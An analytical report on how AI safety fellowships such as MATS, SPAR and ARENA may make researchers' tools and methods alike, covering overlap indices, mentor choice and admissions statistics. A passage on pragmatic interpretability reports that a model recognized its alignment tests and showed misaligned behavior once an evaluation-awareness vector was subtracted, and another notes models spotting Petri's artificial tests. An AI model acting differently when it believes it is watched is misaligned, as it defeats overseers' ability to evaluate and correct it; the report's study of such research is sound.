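The overlap between two projects is the number of items that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in at least one. It is 0 if the projects share nothing and 1 if their lists are identical.

The following six projects are invented. All of them look for the parts of a model that carry out a task.

| Project | Libraries | Base model | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
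| Alumnus 1 | TransformerLens, SAELens | GPT-2 small | Indirect objects |
| Alumnus 2 | TransformerLens | GPT-2 small | Indirect objects |
| Alumnus 3 | TransformerLens, SAELens | Gemma | True and false statements |
| Outsider 1 | nnsight | GPT-2 small | Indirect objects |
| Outsider 2 | pyvene | Llama | CausalGym |
| Outsider 3 | TransformerLens | Llama | Indirect objects |

Pyvene is a Stanford library for intervening on a model's internals, and CausalGym is a set of linguistic tasks for testing interpretability methods. The first two alumni use four items between them and share three, so their similarity is 0.75. The other two pairs of alumni score 0.33 and 0.17. The three alumni pairs average 0.42, compared with 0.13 for the three pairs of outsiders.

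In this example, the gap comes entirely from libraries, for which the alumni average 0.67 on the index and the outsiders 0. Both groups average 0.33 for base models and 0.33 for test sets, so the alumni share more software than the outsiders do but are no more alike in the models and tests they use.

The result also depends on how the researchers clean the lists. Suppose all six projects also used PyTorch and two other general-purpose libraries. Counting these would raise the average to 0.62 for alumni and 0.44 for outsiders, so alumni would seem only slightly more alike than outsiders. Researchers must also decide how to count SAELens and TransformerLens, which are linked. Treating them as one library gives the alumni an average of 0.47, but ignoring TransformerLens wherever SAELens is present gives 0.23. As with categories of methods, researchers should settle this rule in advance.

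The index also depends on the length of the lists. A project with three items and one with twelve can't score above 0.25, even if the longer list contains everything on the shorter one. If alumni write larger repositories than outsiders, or document them better, the index could change for reasons unrelated to their choice of tools.

Finding outsiders' projects takes some work. In July 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub topics* listed 64 repositories that their owners had tagged "mechanistic-interpretability". The list includes research code, but also reading lists, a student's final project, a personal website and data on a tuberculosis enzyme. A search by tag would therefore provide only candidates for matching.

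### From a shared tool to a shared method

Researchers can use the same library for many methods. TransformerLens's documentation lists research that used the library to train probes, to find circuits automatically, and to follow a small model as it suddenly learned to generalize. Inspect is broader, because its users can write tests of coding, reasoning, factual knowledge or an agent's behavior. Two alumni who use Inspect may share only a way of running experiments and storing the results.

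People can also use different libraries for the same method. Activation patching, for instance, replaces some of a model's activations with those from another input to find which ones affect the answer. Researchers can do this in TransformerLens, nnsight, pyvene or graphpatch, a small library written for the purpose. ARENA participants build attribution graphs from scratch before they learn circuit-tracer, so they could later use the method without the library. Comparing dependency lists would therefore overstate the differences between these people's methods.

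Petri determines much more of a project's method than Inspect does. It provides a simulated conversation, an automated judge and a list of behaviors to score, which together come close to defining what counts as a worrying result. Anthropic acknowledges that models often recognize Petri's tests from artificial details, which makes their behavior a poor guide to how they act elsewhere. It has released an add-on intended to make the tests more realistic. Projects that relied on Petri's original setup could all share this flaw, whereas projects that used Inspect for unrelated tests might share only software bugs.

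A tool may also be common because it is the best one available. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* reports that Apollo replaced its own testing framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, partly to avoid duplicating effort. According to AISI, Apollo also valued features that would have taken it months to build. METR, which also tests advanced models, built its own platform on top of Inspect. These organizations chose Inspect on its merits, and alumni may have done the same.

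The tool can also limit the choice of model. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) explains that earlier versions of the library needed a separate implementation of every type of model, so support for new models lagged behind the field. Version 2.0 covered roughly two dozen model families, while version 3.0, released in April 2026, covers 48 architectures. If two older projects both used TransformerLens and GPT-2 small, they may share the model because they share the library, and counting the library and the model as two separate similarities would overstate the evidence.

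### Patterns that would point to a program

The most useful pattern would be a correlation between attendance and tool use among people who work on the same topic. Suppose 70% of alumni who study deception in language models use a certain library, compared with 30% of similar outsiders. If 65% of those alumni had used it before admission, the program can account for little of the gap. If only 30% had, and most of the others began during the program, training is a much better explanation. Changes in the projects that mentors offer could also produce this pattern, unless the gap persists in projects that alumni later choose themselves.

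Researchers could use ARENA's new exercises to test the effect of a course. ARENA 7.0 ended on February 6, 2026, and ARENA planned to add the exercises to its main course on March 1. Researchers could compare projects by participants from just before and just after the change, choosing projects on the same topics that began in the same months. If the later participants were much more likely to use circuit-tracer or Petri, the course would be a likely cause, since both groups had access to the same software. The difference might understate the effect, because earlier participants could study the new exercises online.

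Shared arbitrary choices are stronger evidence of a course's influence than shared useful ones, because researchers are more likely to independently choose the same good library than the same unusual variable names or unexplained settings. TransformerLens's documentation describes ARENA's tutorials as "full of snippets to copy", so copied code could be a visible trace of the course. Older versions of TransformerLens adjusted a model's weights by default when loading it, while version 3.0 leaves them unchanged unless the user asks for the adjustment. Researchers could check whether alumni who switched to the new version restored the old setting more often than outsiders did, and whether they gave a reason. *New ARENA material* already encourages participants to use language models to work faster. As more people write code with AI, such traces may become harder to interpret, because an AI assistant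 may suggest the same library and settings to alumni and outsiders.

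## Which mentors and projects the programs offer

Fellows learn mainly from the mentors and projects a program offers. If a program takes on more interpretability mentors one year, more of its alumni will use interpretability methods afterward, whether or not the training changed how any individual works. A trend in alumni's methods is therefore hard to interpret without a record of which mentors each cohort had.

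### How MATS chooses mentors

MATS has published a detailed account of how it chose mentors for Winter 2024-25, a process it calls a "chain of trust". The program picks advisors, the advisors' ratings largely determine who becomes a mentor, the mentors pick fellows, and the fellows often pick their specific projects. This lets MATS staff oversee every step without being experts in every branch of the field.

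MATS listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30 and used the 12 who were available. They came from nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers, and most worked in several fields. Six did some kind of interpretability research and six worked on control or red-teaming, but only one worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what agents are and how they reason.

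The 87 people who applied to be mentors wanted about 223 fellows in total, and MATS expected to have room for 80. Advisors scored each applicant out of 10, recommended a number of fellows, and reported their confidence and any conflicts of interest. They mostly rated people in their own areas, and the median applicant had four ratings. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or higher. It also accepted some who scored between 5 and 7 to widen the mix of research, partly to offset possible biases among the advisors. For neglected areas, it paid special attention to the specialists' ratings. It made at least one exception, for a very prominent researcher who applied late.

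Averaging advisors' scores favors applicants on whom the advisors agree. Someone with four scores of 7 passes the threshold, while someone with two scores of 10 and two of 3 averages 6.5 and depends on the rule about variety to get in. The second applicant may offer an approach that nobody else does. Without that rule, a program that averaged scores could end up with similar mentors even if no advisor wanted this.

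Interpretability had the lowest acceptance rate of the five tracks. MATS accepted seven of its 24 applicants (29%), compared with 31 of the 62 in the other tracks (50%), so interpretability's share fell from 28% of applicants to 18% of accepted mentors. Oversight and control had the highest rate, with 11 of 18 accepted. The fall in interpretability's share fits MATS's earlier plan to support less mechanistic interpretability. A shortage of sympathetic advisors is an unlikely explanation, since half of the advisors did interpretability research themselves. However, the numbers are small. If MATS had picked 38 of the 86 applicants at random, interpretability's acceptance rate would have differed from the others' by at least this much about one time in ten.

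MATS has also become much more selective about mentors. It accepted every mentor applicant in Summer 2022, 44% for Winter 2024-25 and 27% for Winter 2026. When a program accepts everyone, its mentors are the people who volunteer. At 27%, the advisors' preferences matter much more and could make the mix of mentors narrower or wider than the applicant pool. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show which happened.

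### Whether outsiders can check the choice

MATS at first published only totals for its advisors, such as how many worked in each field. A commenter on the account objected that these totals gave outsiders too little information to audit the chain of trust, since knowing that an advisor had worked at a leading AI company, for example, revealed little about that person's judgment. The commenter wanted MATS to name at least the advisors who agreed to it.

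MATS replied that it had promised not to identify advisors without their consent, so that advisors could rate people honestly without fear of reprisals. It compared this to anonymous peer review at journals. The commenter answered that anonymous review is a recent invention without a great track record, and that a funder in the field had benefited from naming even a minority of its recommenders.

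MATS later named ten of the 12 advisors, while the other two asked to remain anonymous. It also named five people who joined the ten as advisors for Summer 2025, when 115 people applied to be mentors. Outsiders can now look up what the named advisors work on and whom they work with, but they still can't see the ratings. They therefore can't tell whether the mix changed because the 12 advisors rated interpretability applicants poorly or because the program passed over some who scored well enough in order to add variety.

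### What the programs have offered

Several counts give interpretability's share of what a program offered or what its fellows worked on.

| Program and cohort | What was counted | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, Winter 2023-24 | Presentations that featured interpretability | 52% |
| MATS, Winter 2024-25 | Accepted mentors, by track | 18% |
| MATS, Winter 2024-25 | Fellows, by their mentor's track | 23% |
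| SPAR, spring 2026 | Projects tagged "mechanistic interpretability" | 14% |

Interpretability probably became less dominant at MATS, but the apparent steep decline in the table can't show by how much, because the figures aren't directly comparable. A talk about control that relied on a probe could count toward the 52%, while the fellow who gave it would count under oversight and control in the breakdown that gives the 23%. The SPAR figure describes a different program and counts projects rather than people.

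Changes in MATS's labels make the record harder to extend. According to a copy of its program page at Longterm Wiki, the tracks for summer 2026 were Empirical, Policy and Strategy, Theory, Technical Governance, and Compute Infrastructure. Interpretability is now only one part of Empirical, so its share could double or halve without changing the track totals. Researchers would have to label every cohort's streams by the same scheme, working from the descriptions of individual streams. *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, an analysis of the summer 2026 cohort, already groups streams into families by the kind of research they do, but it does so to learn whether the qualities sought in applicants differ between families.

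The mentors also change between cohorts. MATS listed 23 mentors for Winter 2023-24, though its headline figure was 20, and 16 of the 23 were new. According to MATS, three streams dropped out before or during the summer 2026 cohort. One was led by Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who co-authored the Winter 2023-24 cohort's test of published circuits.

SPAR's spring 2026 list describes all 137 projects and names their mentors, which makes it more informative than track totals. Each project has one or more tags. The most common are "alignment" (32 projects), "international governance" (22), "evaluations" (20), "mechanistic interpretability" (19) and "AI security" (19).

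The tags mostly describe topics, so they are a poor guide to methods. Two projects tagged only "chain of thought" would use steering vectors to change how models reason in writing. Another, tagged only "alignment", would train one model to provoke strange behavior in a second, with rewards based on the second model's internal activations. Shutdown-Bench, a planned benchmark to test whether models let people shut them down, doesn't have the "evaluations" tag. The projects tagged "mechanistic interpretability" include work with linear probes, a study of one-layer networks, and AI agents that would explain circuits automatically. To measure the supply of methods, researchers would have to read the project descriptions and classify them by method.

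A topic's share of the list can also depend on just a few people. Aaron Scher and Charles Martinet together offered eight of the 22 international governance projects. If neither had taken part and nobody had replaced them, the topic's share would have fallen from 16% to 11%. An observer might then have wrongly concluded that new researchers were losing interest in international agreements, when the drop was due to the absence of two mentors.

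*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) takes projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labels each with research themes from a single shared set. Garg had read many such lists while applying for research jobs, and came to see each project as a senior researcher's bet on what is worth pursuing.

This design avoids the problem of each program using its own labels, and it can show whether different programs offer the same topics. But themes are closer to topics than to methods. The units also differ, since a MATS stream may take several fellows full-time while a SPAR project is part-time. If each counts once, the totals describe what mentors proposed, not how many people they will train. A mentor who works in two programs may also be counted twice. If researchers annotated new lists the same way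 every year, they could compare changes in what the programs offer with trends in alumni's work.

### Separating the mix of tracks from changes within them

A cohort's use of a method depends on how many fellows are in each track and how common the method is within each track. Let wₖ be the share of fellows in track k, and mₖ the share of those fellows who use the method. The method's share of the whole cohort is

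M = Σ wₖmₖ

The change in M between two cohorts has two parts:

ΔM = Σ (change in wₖ) × (average mₖ) + Σ (average wₖ) × (change in mₖ)

Each average is the mean of the values in the two cohorts. The first sum is the part due to the changing mix of tracks, and the second is the part due to change within tracks.

Suppose interpretability grows from 25% to 50% of fellows between two cohorts. In both cohorts, 80% of interpretability fellows use a certain method, compared with 10% of everyone else. The method's overall share is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10% = 27.5% in the first cohort and 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45% in the second. The whole increase of 17.5 percentage points comes from the change in the mix of tracks, because usage within tracks stayed the same.

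Now suppose the method also spreads outside interpretability, from 10% to 20% of fellows there. The overall share rises to 50%, an increase of 22.5 points. The mix accounts for 0.25 × (80 − 15) = 16.25 points, where 15 is the average of 10 and 20. Change within tracks accounts for the other 6.25 points, which is the average share of fellows outside interpretability (0.625) multiplied by the 10-point rise. If the researcher used the first cohort's values instead of averages, the two parts would be 17.5 and 7.5 points, which add up to 2.5 points more than the actual increase.

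The mix can also hide a change in how people work. Suppose interpretability falls from 50% of fellows to 25%, and 80% of its fellows still use a particular method. If the share of all fellows using that method stays at 45%, its use outside interpretability must have risen from 10% to 33%. A researcher who looked only at MATS's totals might therefore miss interpretability methods spreading into control and evaluations.

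MATS's decisions in Winter 2024-25 would have been enough to change a method's overall share. With the same invented rates of 80% and 10% and that cohort's real mixes of tracks, the method's share would have been 30% using the mentor applicants' mix, 23% using the accepted mentors' mix and 26% using the fellows' mix. Choosing mentors would have lowered the share by about 7 points, and giving interpretability mentors more fellows than average would then have raised it by about 3.

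A public disagreement about MATS involved the same distinction. One critic claimed that half the people finishing recent cohorts could hardly say why AI might threaten human survival, and blamed the way MATS evaluates people. MATS rejected that figure, but agreed that fellows probably spent more time on experiments, relative to reading about strategy, than three years earlier. It attributed what the critic had noticed to a shift from theoretical to empirical mentors and agendas. In terms of the formula, the critic suspected that the program was finding or producing a different kind of researcher, while MATS thought that the mix of mentors and agendas had changed. Neither side gave figures by type of mentor, which would have shown whether fellows with theoretical mentors had changed too.

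Even if the mix of mentors and projects explains an entire trend, the field may still end up with shared blind spots. A program could correct the mix by choosing other mentors, but a change within tracks might call for different teaching.

### When a mentor changes direction

The formula misses some effects of mentor supply, because mentors sometimes change their methods while staying in the same track. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind did this in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published around the start of that December, describes how the team had given up on complete reverse-engineering over the past year and turned to pragmatic interpretability.

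Under this approach, researchers choose a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that should track progress toward a goal for future ones. They begin with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, training a probe, adding a steering vector or reading the model's written reasoning. They develop more complicated methods only after these fail.

The team's main example was Anthropic's testing of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become good at recognizing them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector representing awareness of being tested, misaligned behavior appeared about 8% of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it. Nanda (2025) used the same example to argue for the new approach in a talk, *Our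 Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It judged them mostly by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with few active features, but later concluded that this had taught it little about whether they were useful. Practical tests were more informative, such as one showing that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders largely failed to handle unfamiliar data better, as the researchers had expected them to. The researchers still considered sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things in a model that nobody had thought to look for. They found it better to build a dataset when the target was known, and they made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

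Some commenters on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* disagreed with the change. One researcher argued that planning for impact within ten years steers people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. The researcher also feared that the next generation would give up on a fundamental understanding of intelligence before learning that they could aim for one. Others replied that most progress is incremental. A longtime skeptic of mechanistic interpretability called the outcome foreseeable and blamed the approach's years of dominance partly on the community's "genius worship culture". If the skeptic is right, many researchers converged partly because they admired the same few people, and could have done so without attending a program.

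Nanda's MATS stream soon took up the new direction. An earlier program page, MATS's *AI Interpretability*, described Nanda's team as reverse-engineering the algorithms that networks learn. A later page, MATS's *Neel Nanda*, describes a "pragmatic approach" that can include methods that don't look inside the model, such as editing its written reasoning. By August 2025, Nanda had told applicants that the stream's research interests had changed.

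One mentor's change of direction can also affect people who don't complete the stream. According to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a mailing-list notice, about 32 candidates would take part in a five-week online phase, and only some would continue to the main program. That is more than a quarter of the size of the whole summer cohort. Applications were due on December 23, about three weeks after the team published its new approach, so the change may also have influenced who applied.

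Suppose a researcher compared Nanda's fellows from 2024 with those from 2026 and found less use of sparse autoencoders and more use of prompting and probes. Because the track, stream and mentor would be the same, the formula would count the entire difference as change within tracks. Yet the change would have come from the conclusions Nanda drew from experiments. A researcher could detect this by also coding the methods in papers that mentors write without fellows. If the mentor's own methods changed in the same direction at the same time, the fellows' new methods would be evidence that what the mentor offered had changed, rather than that the program was making people more alike.

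The change could make fellows' methods more or less varied. Researchers who are free to use whatever works could end up with a wider range of methods than researchers who all train sparse autoencoders, but the rule of trying simple methods first might lead most of them to the same few. Even if methods diversify, the framing may become more uniform, because a project now counts as successful when it does well on a proxy task. A study that recorded only methods would not detect that change in framing.

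Alumni who left the stream before the change are a useful test because they learned the older approach and nobody now assigns their projects. If they keep using sparse autoencoders while similar researchers elsewhere abandon them, their training has probably had a lasting effect. If they switch at the same time as everyone else, they are more likely to be following the evidence or fashion in the field. If they switch earlier than similar researchers, they may still be following their former mentor. The same study could check whether alumni now working for Nanda account for the result.

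### Alumni who return as mentors

Other former fellows besides Nina Panickssery have become MATS mentors. Jesse Hoogland, who like Panickssery had been a fellow under Evan Hubinger, was mentoring by Winter 2023-24. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists Marius Hobbhahn as both an alumnus and a mentor, and he was also one of the advisors who rated mentor applicants for Winter 2024-25 and Summer 2025. At least five of the 15 advisors MATS has named have been MATS mentors.

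These overlapping roles could create a feedback loop in which fellows learn a method, return to teach it and favor new mentors who use it. MATS required advisors to declare conflicts of interest and ignored any ratings they gave themselves, but advisors with similar training could still prefer similar kinds of work.

MATS does not appear to have published the share of its mentors who are alumni. SPAR's list gives a rough idea of how often people from more selective programs go on to mentor. On 16 of its 137 projects, or 12%, at least one mentor listed MATS or the Anthropic Fellows Program as an affiliation. Eleven projects had a mentor who listed MATS and six had one who listed the Anthropic program, with one project in both groups. The true share of projects with an alumnus as mentor could be higher or lower, because some of these mentors may have been current fellows or staff, and other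 mentors may be alumni who listed only their present employer.

The projects these 16 groups offered were fairly varied. They included a security standard for data centers, tests of self-awareness in language models, and a study of how AI systems might simplify their own values. Three of the 16 (19%) had the "mechanistic interpretability" tag, compared with 16 of the other 121 (13%). With only 16 projects, the difference could easily be chance.

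Alumni who return as mentors don't necessarily make a program less varied. If fellows copied their mentors' methods exactly and were all equally likely to return, the next set of mentors would on average have the same mix of methods as the last. Rare methods could still disappear, since a method with only one mentor would be lost if none of that mentor's fellows returned. A method would also become more common if the fellows who used it were more likely to return, perhaps because it produces papers quickly or because advisors prefer it.

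The loop is weaker when more mentors come from outside. Suppose 30% of mentors use a certain method, all of their fellows adopt it, and those fellows are twice as likely as others to become mentors. The method's share among returning alumni will be 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or 46%. If alumni make up a quarter of the next set of mentors, and 30% of the outsiders use the method, its share among all mentors will rise to 34%. With the same proportions in later rounds, it will level off at about 36%. If every mentor were an alumnus, the share would keep rising toward 100%. Outside mentors can limit the loop's effect, provided that they don't all use the same method themselves.

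To measure how strong the loop is, researchers would need to know which programs each mentor attended and who supervised them there. They could then compare fellows' methods with those of their mentor's former mentor. If Panickssery's fellows had never worked with Hubinger but used methods closer to his than other fellows in the same track and cohort did, this would suggest that methods pass from one generation to the next. The comparison should leave out pairs in which the mentor and former mentor share an employer, because the fellows might be learning the employer's methods.

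## How applicants are selected

A selection effect arises if people who use certain methods are more likely to get in. Suppose 2,000 people apply, with 400 using each of five methods. If the program admits 10% of the applicants using either of two methods and 3% of everyone else, it will have 116 fellows, and their effective number of methods will be 3.7, compared with 5 among the applicants.

In May 2026 MATS completed 31 analyses of its admissions, mostly about cohort 10.0 (summer 2026) but with some data going back to cohort 6.0. The data show what kinds of people the process favored, but not how large this selection effect is, because they cover applicants' skills, connections and opinions rather than their methods.

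### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

Cohort 10.0 was the first with a fully central review of applications. Before that, streams had reviewed their own applicants, with some central scoring in the later cohorts. In the new process, people described their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks. A language model removed those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, then scored the remaining applications against written criteria. MATS combined these scores into a single number, the composite, which largely decided who could apply to streams. Each stream then reviewed its applicants, often with interviews or work tests, and ranked the people it wanted. The counts come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*

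| Stage | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached stream review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a test, interview or ranking from a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Got a ranking from at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 ranked applicants went on a waitlist, so they could serve as a comparison group. The number who reached stream review is uncertain. MATS's description of the process gives about 600, but another MATS analysis lists 1,059 people who applied to streams.

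Seventy-six percent of MATS applicants chose the Empirical track, and 85% of offers went to people who had chosen it. Thirty-one percent chose Theory, and 29% of offers went to people who had chosen that track. Many people chose several tracks, so these figures don't show which track admitted them, but most of the concentration in empirical work was already in the applicant pool.

### The preference for relevant experience

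For the Empirical track, the composite was

C = 0.50 × r × R + 0.35 × T + 0.15 × S

R is the rating for research skills, T for technical execution and S for soft skills. Technical execution was 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. The relevance multiplier, r, was 1.0 if an applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they applied to, 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area and 0.60 if distant.

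Composites range from 0 to 4. If two applicants are rated 3 on everything, but one has directly relevant experience and the other's is distant, their composites will be 3.0 and 2.4. That difference is almost as large as the gap between the average composites of empirical applicants who reached stream review (2.46) and those who did not (1.78), according to MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* Even a rating of 4 for research skills would raise the second applicant only to 2.7.

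The multiplier can favor different methods in different streams, because relevance depends on the stream. Someone with unusual experience gets full credit if a stream does the same unusual work. But the multiplier makes fellows resemble their mentors before they meet, so a study that compared them only at the end of the program would overestimate the mentors' influence. It also disadvantages applicants who would bring a method from a distant field, the kind of fellow PIBBSS sought.

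MATS set the weights and multipliers by judgment and later tested them in *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* The test used AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant ranked by at least one stream has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant ranked by none. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect. None of the other multipliers MATS tried raised the composite's AUC by more than 0.01.

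This shows that the multipliers fit the streams' preferences, not that people with relevant experience do better research. MATS also never tried removing the discount altogether, since the highest value it tested for distant experience was 0.70. The policy and governance tracks applied two multipliers, one for policy relevance and one for technical relevance, according to MATS's *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?*

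Some applicants could advance without meeting the composite score cutoff. MATS sent 14 people to stream review because of excellent coding scores, and streams ranked five of them. It also added 118 people whom the language model recommended for particular streams other than Neel Nanda's, and streams ranked 13 of them. Fourteen of Nanda's trainees fell below the cutoff, but eight still received a ranking, possibly through his separate selection process. These exceptions may have added variety by admitting people the composite would have excluded.

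Having one language model assess everyone could also make fellows more alike, because applicants who use a method the model undervalues would be at a disadvantage in every stream. The model's advice to individual streams probably had little effect of this kind. MATS's *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that the model advised against only 9% of the applications to streams. It had recommended 251 of the 257 applications that streams ranked, though the streams saw its advice before deciding. The scores behind the composite are a more serious concern, since about 60% of those who passed the first screen got no further.

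### Shared views and connections

The application asked applicants to rank several AI risks, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides applicants into fifths by this score. Streams ranked 3.8% of applicants in the lowest fifth and 15.1% in the highest. By these figures, the two highest fifths supplied about 59% of the ranked applicants and the two lowest about 21%.

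People with high scores order the risks similarly because their orderings are close to the reference, while people with low scores can differ from it in many ways. Even before the program began, fellows therefore probably agreed more than applicants did about which risks matter. This is the clearest sign in the data of selection for a shared framing. It does not prove that MATS rejected people for their opinions, because the score was not part of the composite. People who know the field well may both choose the expected order and have stronger research records.

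A test of research taste could also make fellows more alike. Applicants assessed an imaginary research direction, and graders judged their answers. According to MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, streams ranked 47% of applicants whose answers exceeded expectations and 12% of those whose answers fell below them. Taste scores had almost no correlation with the composite (0.03), so the test added a separate criterion. Its effect on how alike fellows were depends on whether graders rewarded a particular approach or any well-argued one.

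Connections mattered too. Each applicant could name two referees, and MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that a referee from an AI safety organization was the best sign of success. Streams ranked 19.6% of applicants who had one, compared with 7.2% of those who did not. Such people made up 11% of applicants but 26% of those ranked. (MATS's commentary says that references from government and policy organizations tended to go with lower success, but its table shows the opposite, with 12.2% of those applicants ranked compared with 8.3% of others.)

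An applicant with a referee in the field has probably worked with people there and may already use their methods. The reference may also reflect ability. In cohort 9.0, mentors rated fellows with such a referee about 0.3 points higher out of 10, according to MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* But once MATS accounted for reviewers' scores, knowing about the referee didn't help predict mentors' ratings.

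About a quarter of the applicants had applied before. In MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants, so almost half of everyone ranked had applied before. Reapplication can make selection harder to separate from training, because MATS advises applicants to build a record relevant to their chosen stream. If rejected applicants follow that advice, take up a mentor's methods and get in the next year, the program has made them more like the mentor without training them. If a study measured their methods only at the successful application, this change would look like a selection effect.

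### The coding test and mentors' ratings

Applicants to several cohorts took CodeSignal's standardized coding test. In MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, the scores predicted admission with an AUC of 0.71 in cohort 7.0, 0.70 in 8.0 and 0.78 in 9.0. But among admitted applicants, the scores were almost uncorrelated with mentors' ratings (−0.11, −0.18 and +0.02).

Admission could produce part of what MATS calls a paradox. Fellows' scores vary less than applicants', which weakens any correlation. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* gives the same warning about a different test, whose 87 takers had all passed several earlier filters. Also, applicants admitted with poor coding scores usually have another strength that made up for them. The better programmers among fellows may therefore be weaker in other ways, which would hide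 any benefit of programming skill. This might also be why better programmers received lower ratings for commitment to the program's mission in all three cohorts.

The coding test favors people who program well, whether or not it predicts good work, and they may be more inclined to run experiments on language models than to prove theorems or interview officials. If the test does little to identify good researchers, dropping it could make fellows more varied without making selection much worse. MATS's analysis recommended dropping it or giving it less weight. MATS still includes a three-to-five-hour coding assessment for Empirical applicants who get far enough in the latest round, which is for the cohort starting in January 2027.

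MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* considered more of the application, including education, existing knowledge and, for the later cohorts, reviewers' scores for things like publication record. Together, these explained 8% of the variance in mentors' ratings in cohort 7.0, 34% in 8.0 and 26% in 9.0. In its commentary, MATS gives the figure as less than 25%, which is true only of cohort 7.0. The two higher figures probably overstate what the features can predict, because the regressions used so few people. With 67 fellows, as in cohort 8.0, seven features made of random numbers would explain about 11% of the variance on average.

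Selection could account for more than a third of any similarity among alumni. Mentors rated how well fellows worked, not which methods they used, and two fellows with the same rating may have used entirely different methods. An application can predict someone's methods well even if it predicts their performance poorly. For example, someone who has already written two papers using probes may well train probes again.

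### Streams that want different people

Streams differ in the strengths they select for, which should make fellows more varied. *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimates how strongly each rating predicted whether at least one stream in a family would rank an applicant.

| Rating | Interpretability (8 streams) | Dangerous-capability evaluations (11 streams) | Control and oversight (13 streams) |
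|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills × relevance | +0.81 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Machine-learning engineering | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| Software engineering | +0.09 | +0.14 | +0.49 |
| Mathematics | +1.16 | −0.11 | +0.15 |
| Soft skills | +0.21 | −0.43 | +0.46 |

The figures are coefficients from logistic regressions. Raising e to a coefficient gives the factor by which the odds of a ranking change when that rating is one standard deviation higher and the others are the same. A mathematics rating one standard deviation higher went with 3.2 times the odds in interpretability streams and about 10% lower odds in capability evaluations. The same difference in soft skills went with 58% higher odds in control and oversight and 35% lower odds in capability evaluations.

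MATS says in its commentary that control and oversight streams gave mathematics a strongly negative weight, but the coefficient in the table is slightly positive. The families therefore differ on mathematics mainly because the interpretability streams strongly preferred it. The estimates are also rough, since at most 60 people in each family's full pool were ranked, and about half of each pool had to be left out because their ratings were incomplete. MATS gives no margins of error.

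If the differences are real, they make the cohort as a whole more varied but the fellows within each family more alike. For example, a researcher who found that interpretability alumni favored mathematical methods could not assume they had learned this from their mentors, because the mentors may have chosen applicants who were already good at mathematics.

In *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, MATS also compared each stream's ranking with the same people's ranking by composite. The correlations for 25 streams ranged from −0.60 to +0.88, and MATS concluded that some streams follow the composite closely while others use different criteria. But this spread is no evidence that streams differ in how closely they follow the composite. Most of these streams ranked ten people or fewer, and if every stream had ordered its list at random, the correlations would have had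 a standard deviation of about 0.41, compared with the actual 0.42.

There is some evidence that many streams share a standard. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* found that applicants with higher composite scores tended to be ranked by more streams, though the correlation was only 0.25. The composite filtered applicants before most streams saw them, so someone ideal for one stream could be rejected before its mentor considered them. Comparing the methods that fellows in cohorts 9.0 and 10.0 used before the program would help show whether central review made the intake more uniform. Researchers would have to account for changes in the applicants and mentors between the two cohorts.

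### Tougher competition and a changing pool

MATS admitted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first opened applications to everyone, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The summer 2025 rate was about 7% among applicants who completed every stage. In summer 2026, MATS made offers to 5.7% of applicants.

Stricter admission does not necessarily make fellows much more alike. Suppose a program admits everyone above a cutoff on one score, the score has a correlation of 0.5 with a preference for experiments over theory, and both follow a bell curve. If the program admits 33% of applicants, the average fellow's preference for experiments will be 0.55 standard deviations stronger than the average applicant's. If it admits 4.3%, the difference will be 1.06 standard deviations. But the spread of preferences among fellows will hardly change, falling from 91% to 89% of the spread among applicants. A rare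 method could still disappear if most people who use it score between the old cutoff and the new one.

The applicants have changed as well. The following figures are from MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

| Cohort | Completed applications | No college | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 1,184 | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 98% |
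| 7.0 | 878 | 2% | 38% | 34% | 24% | 98% |
| 8.0 | 1,454 | 2% | 36% | 33% | 27% | 98% |
| 9.0 | 1,296 | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% | 101% |
| 10.0 | 2,210 | 0% | 35% | 32% | 8% | 75% |

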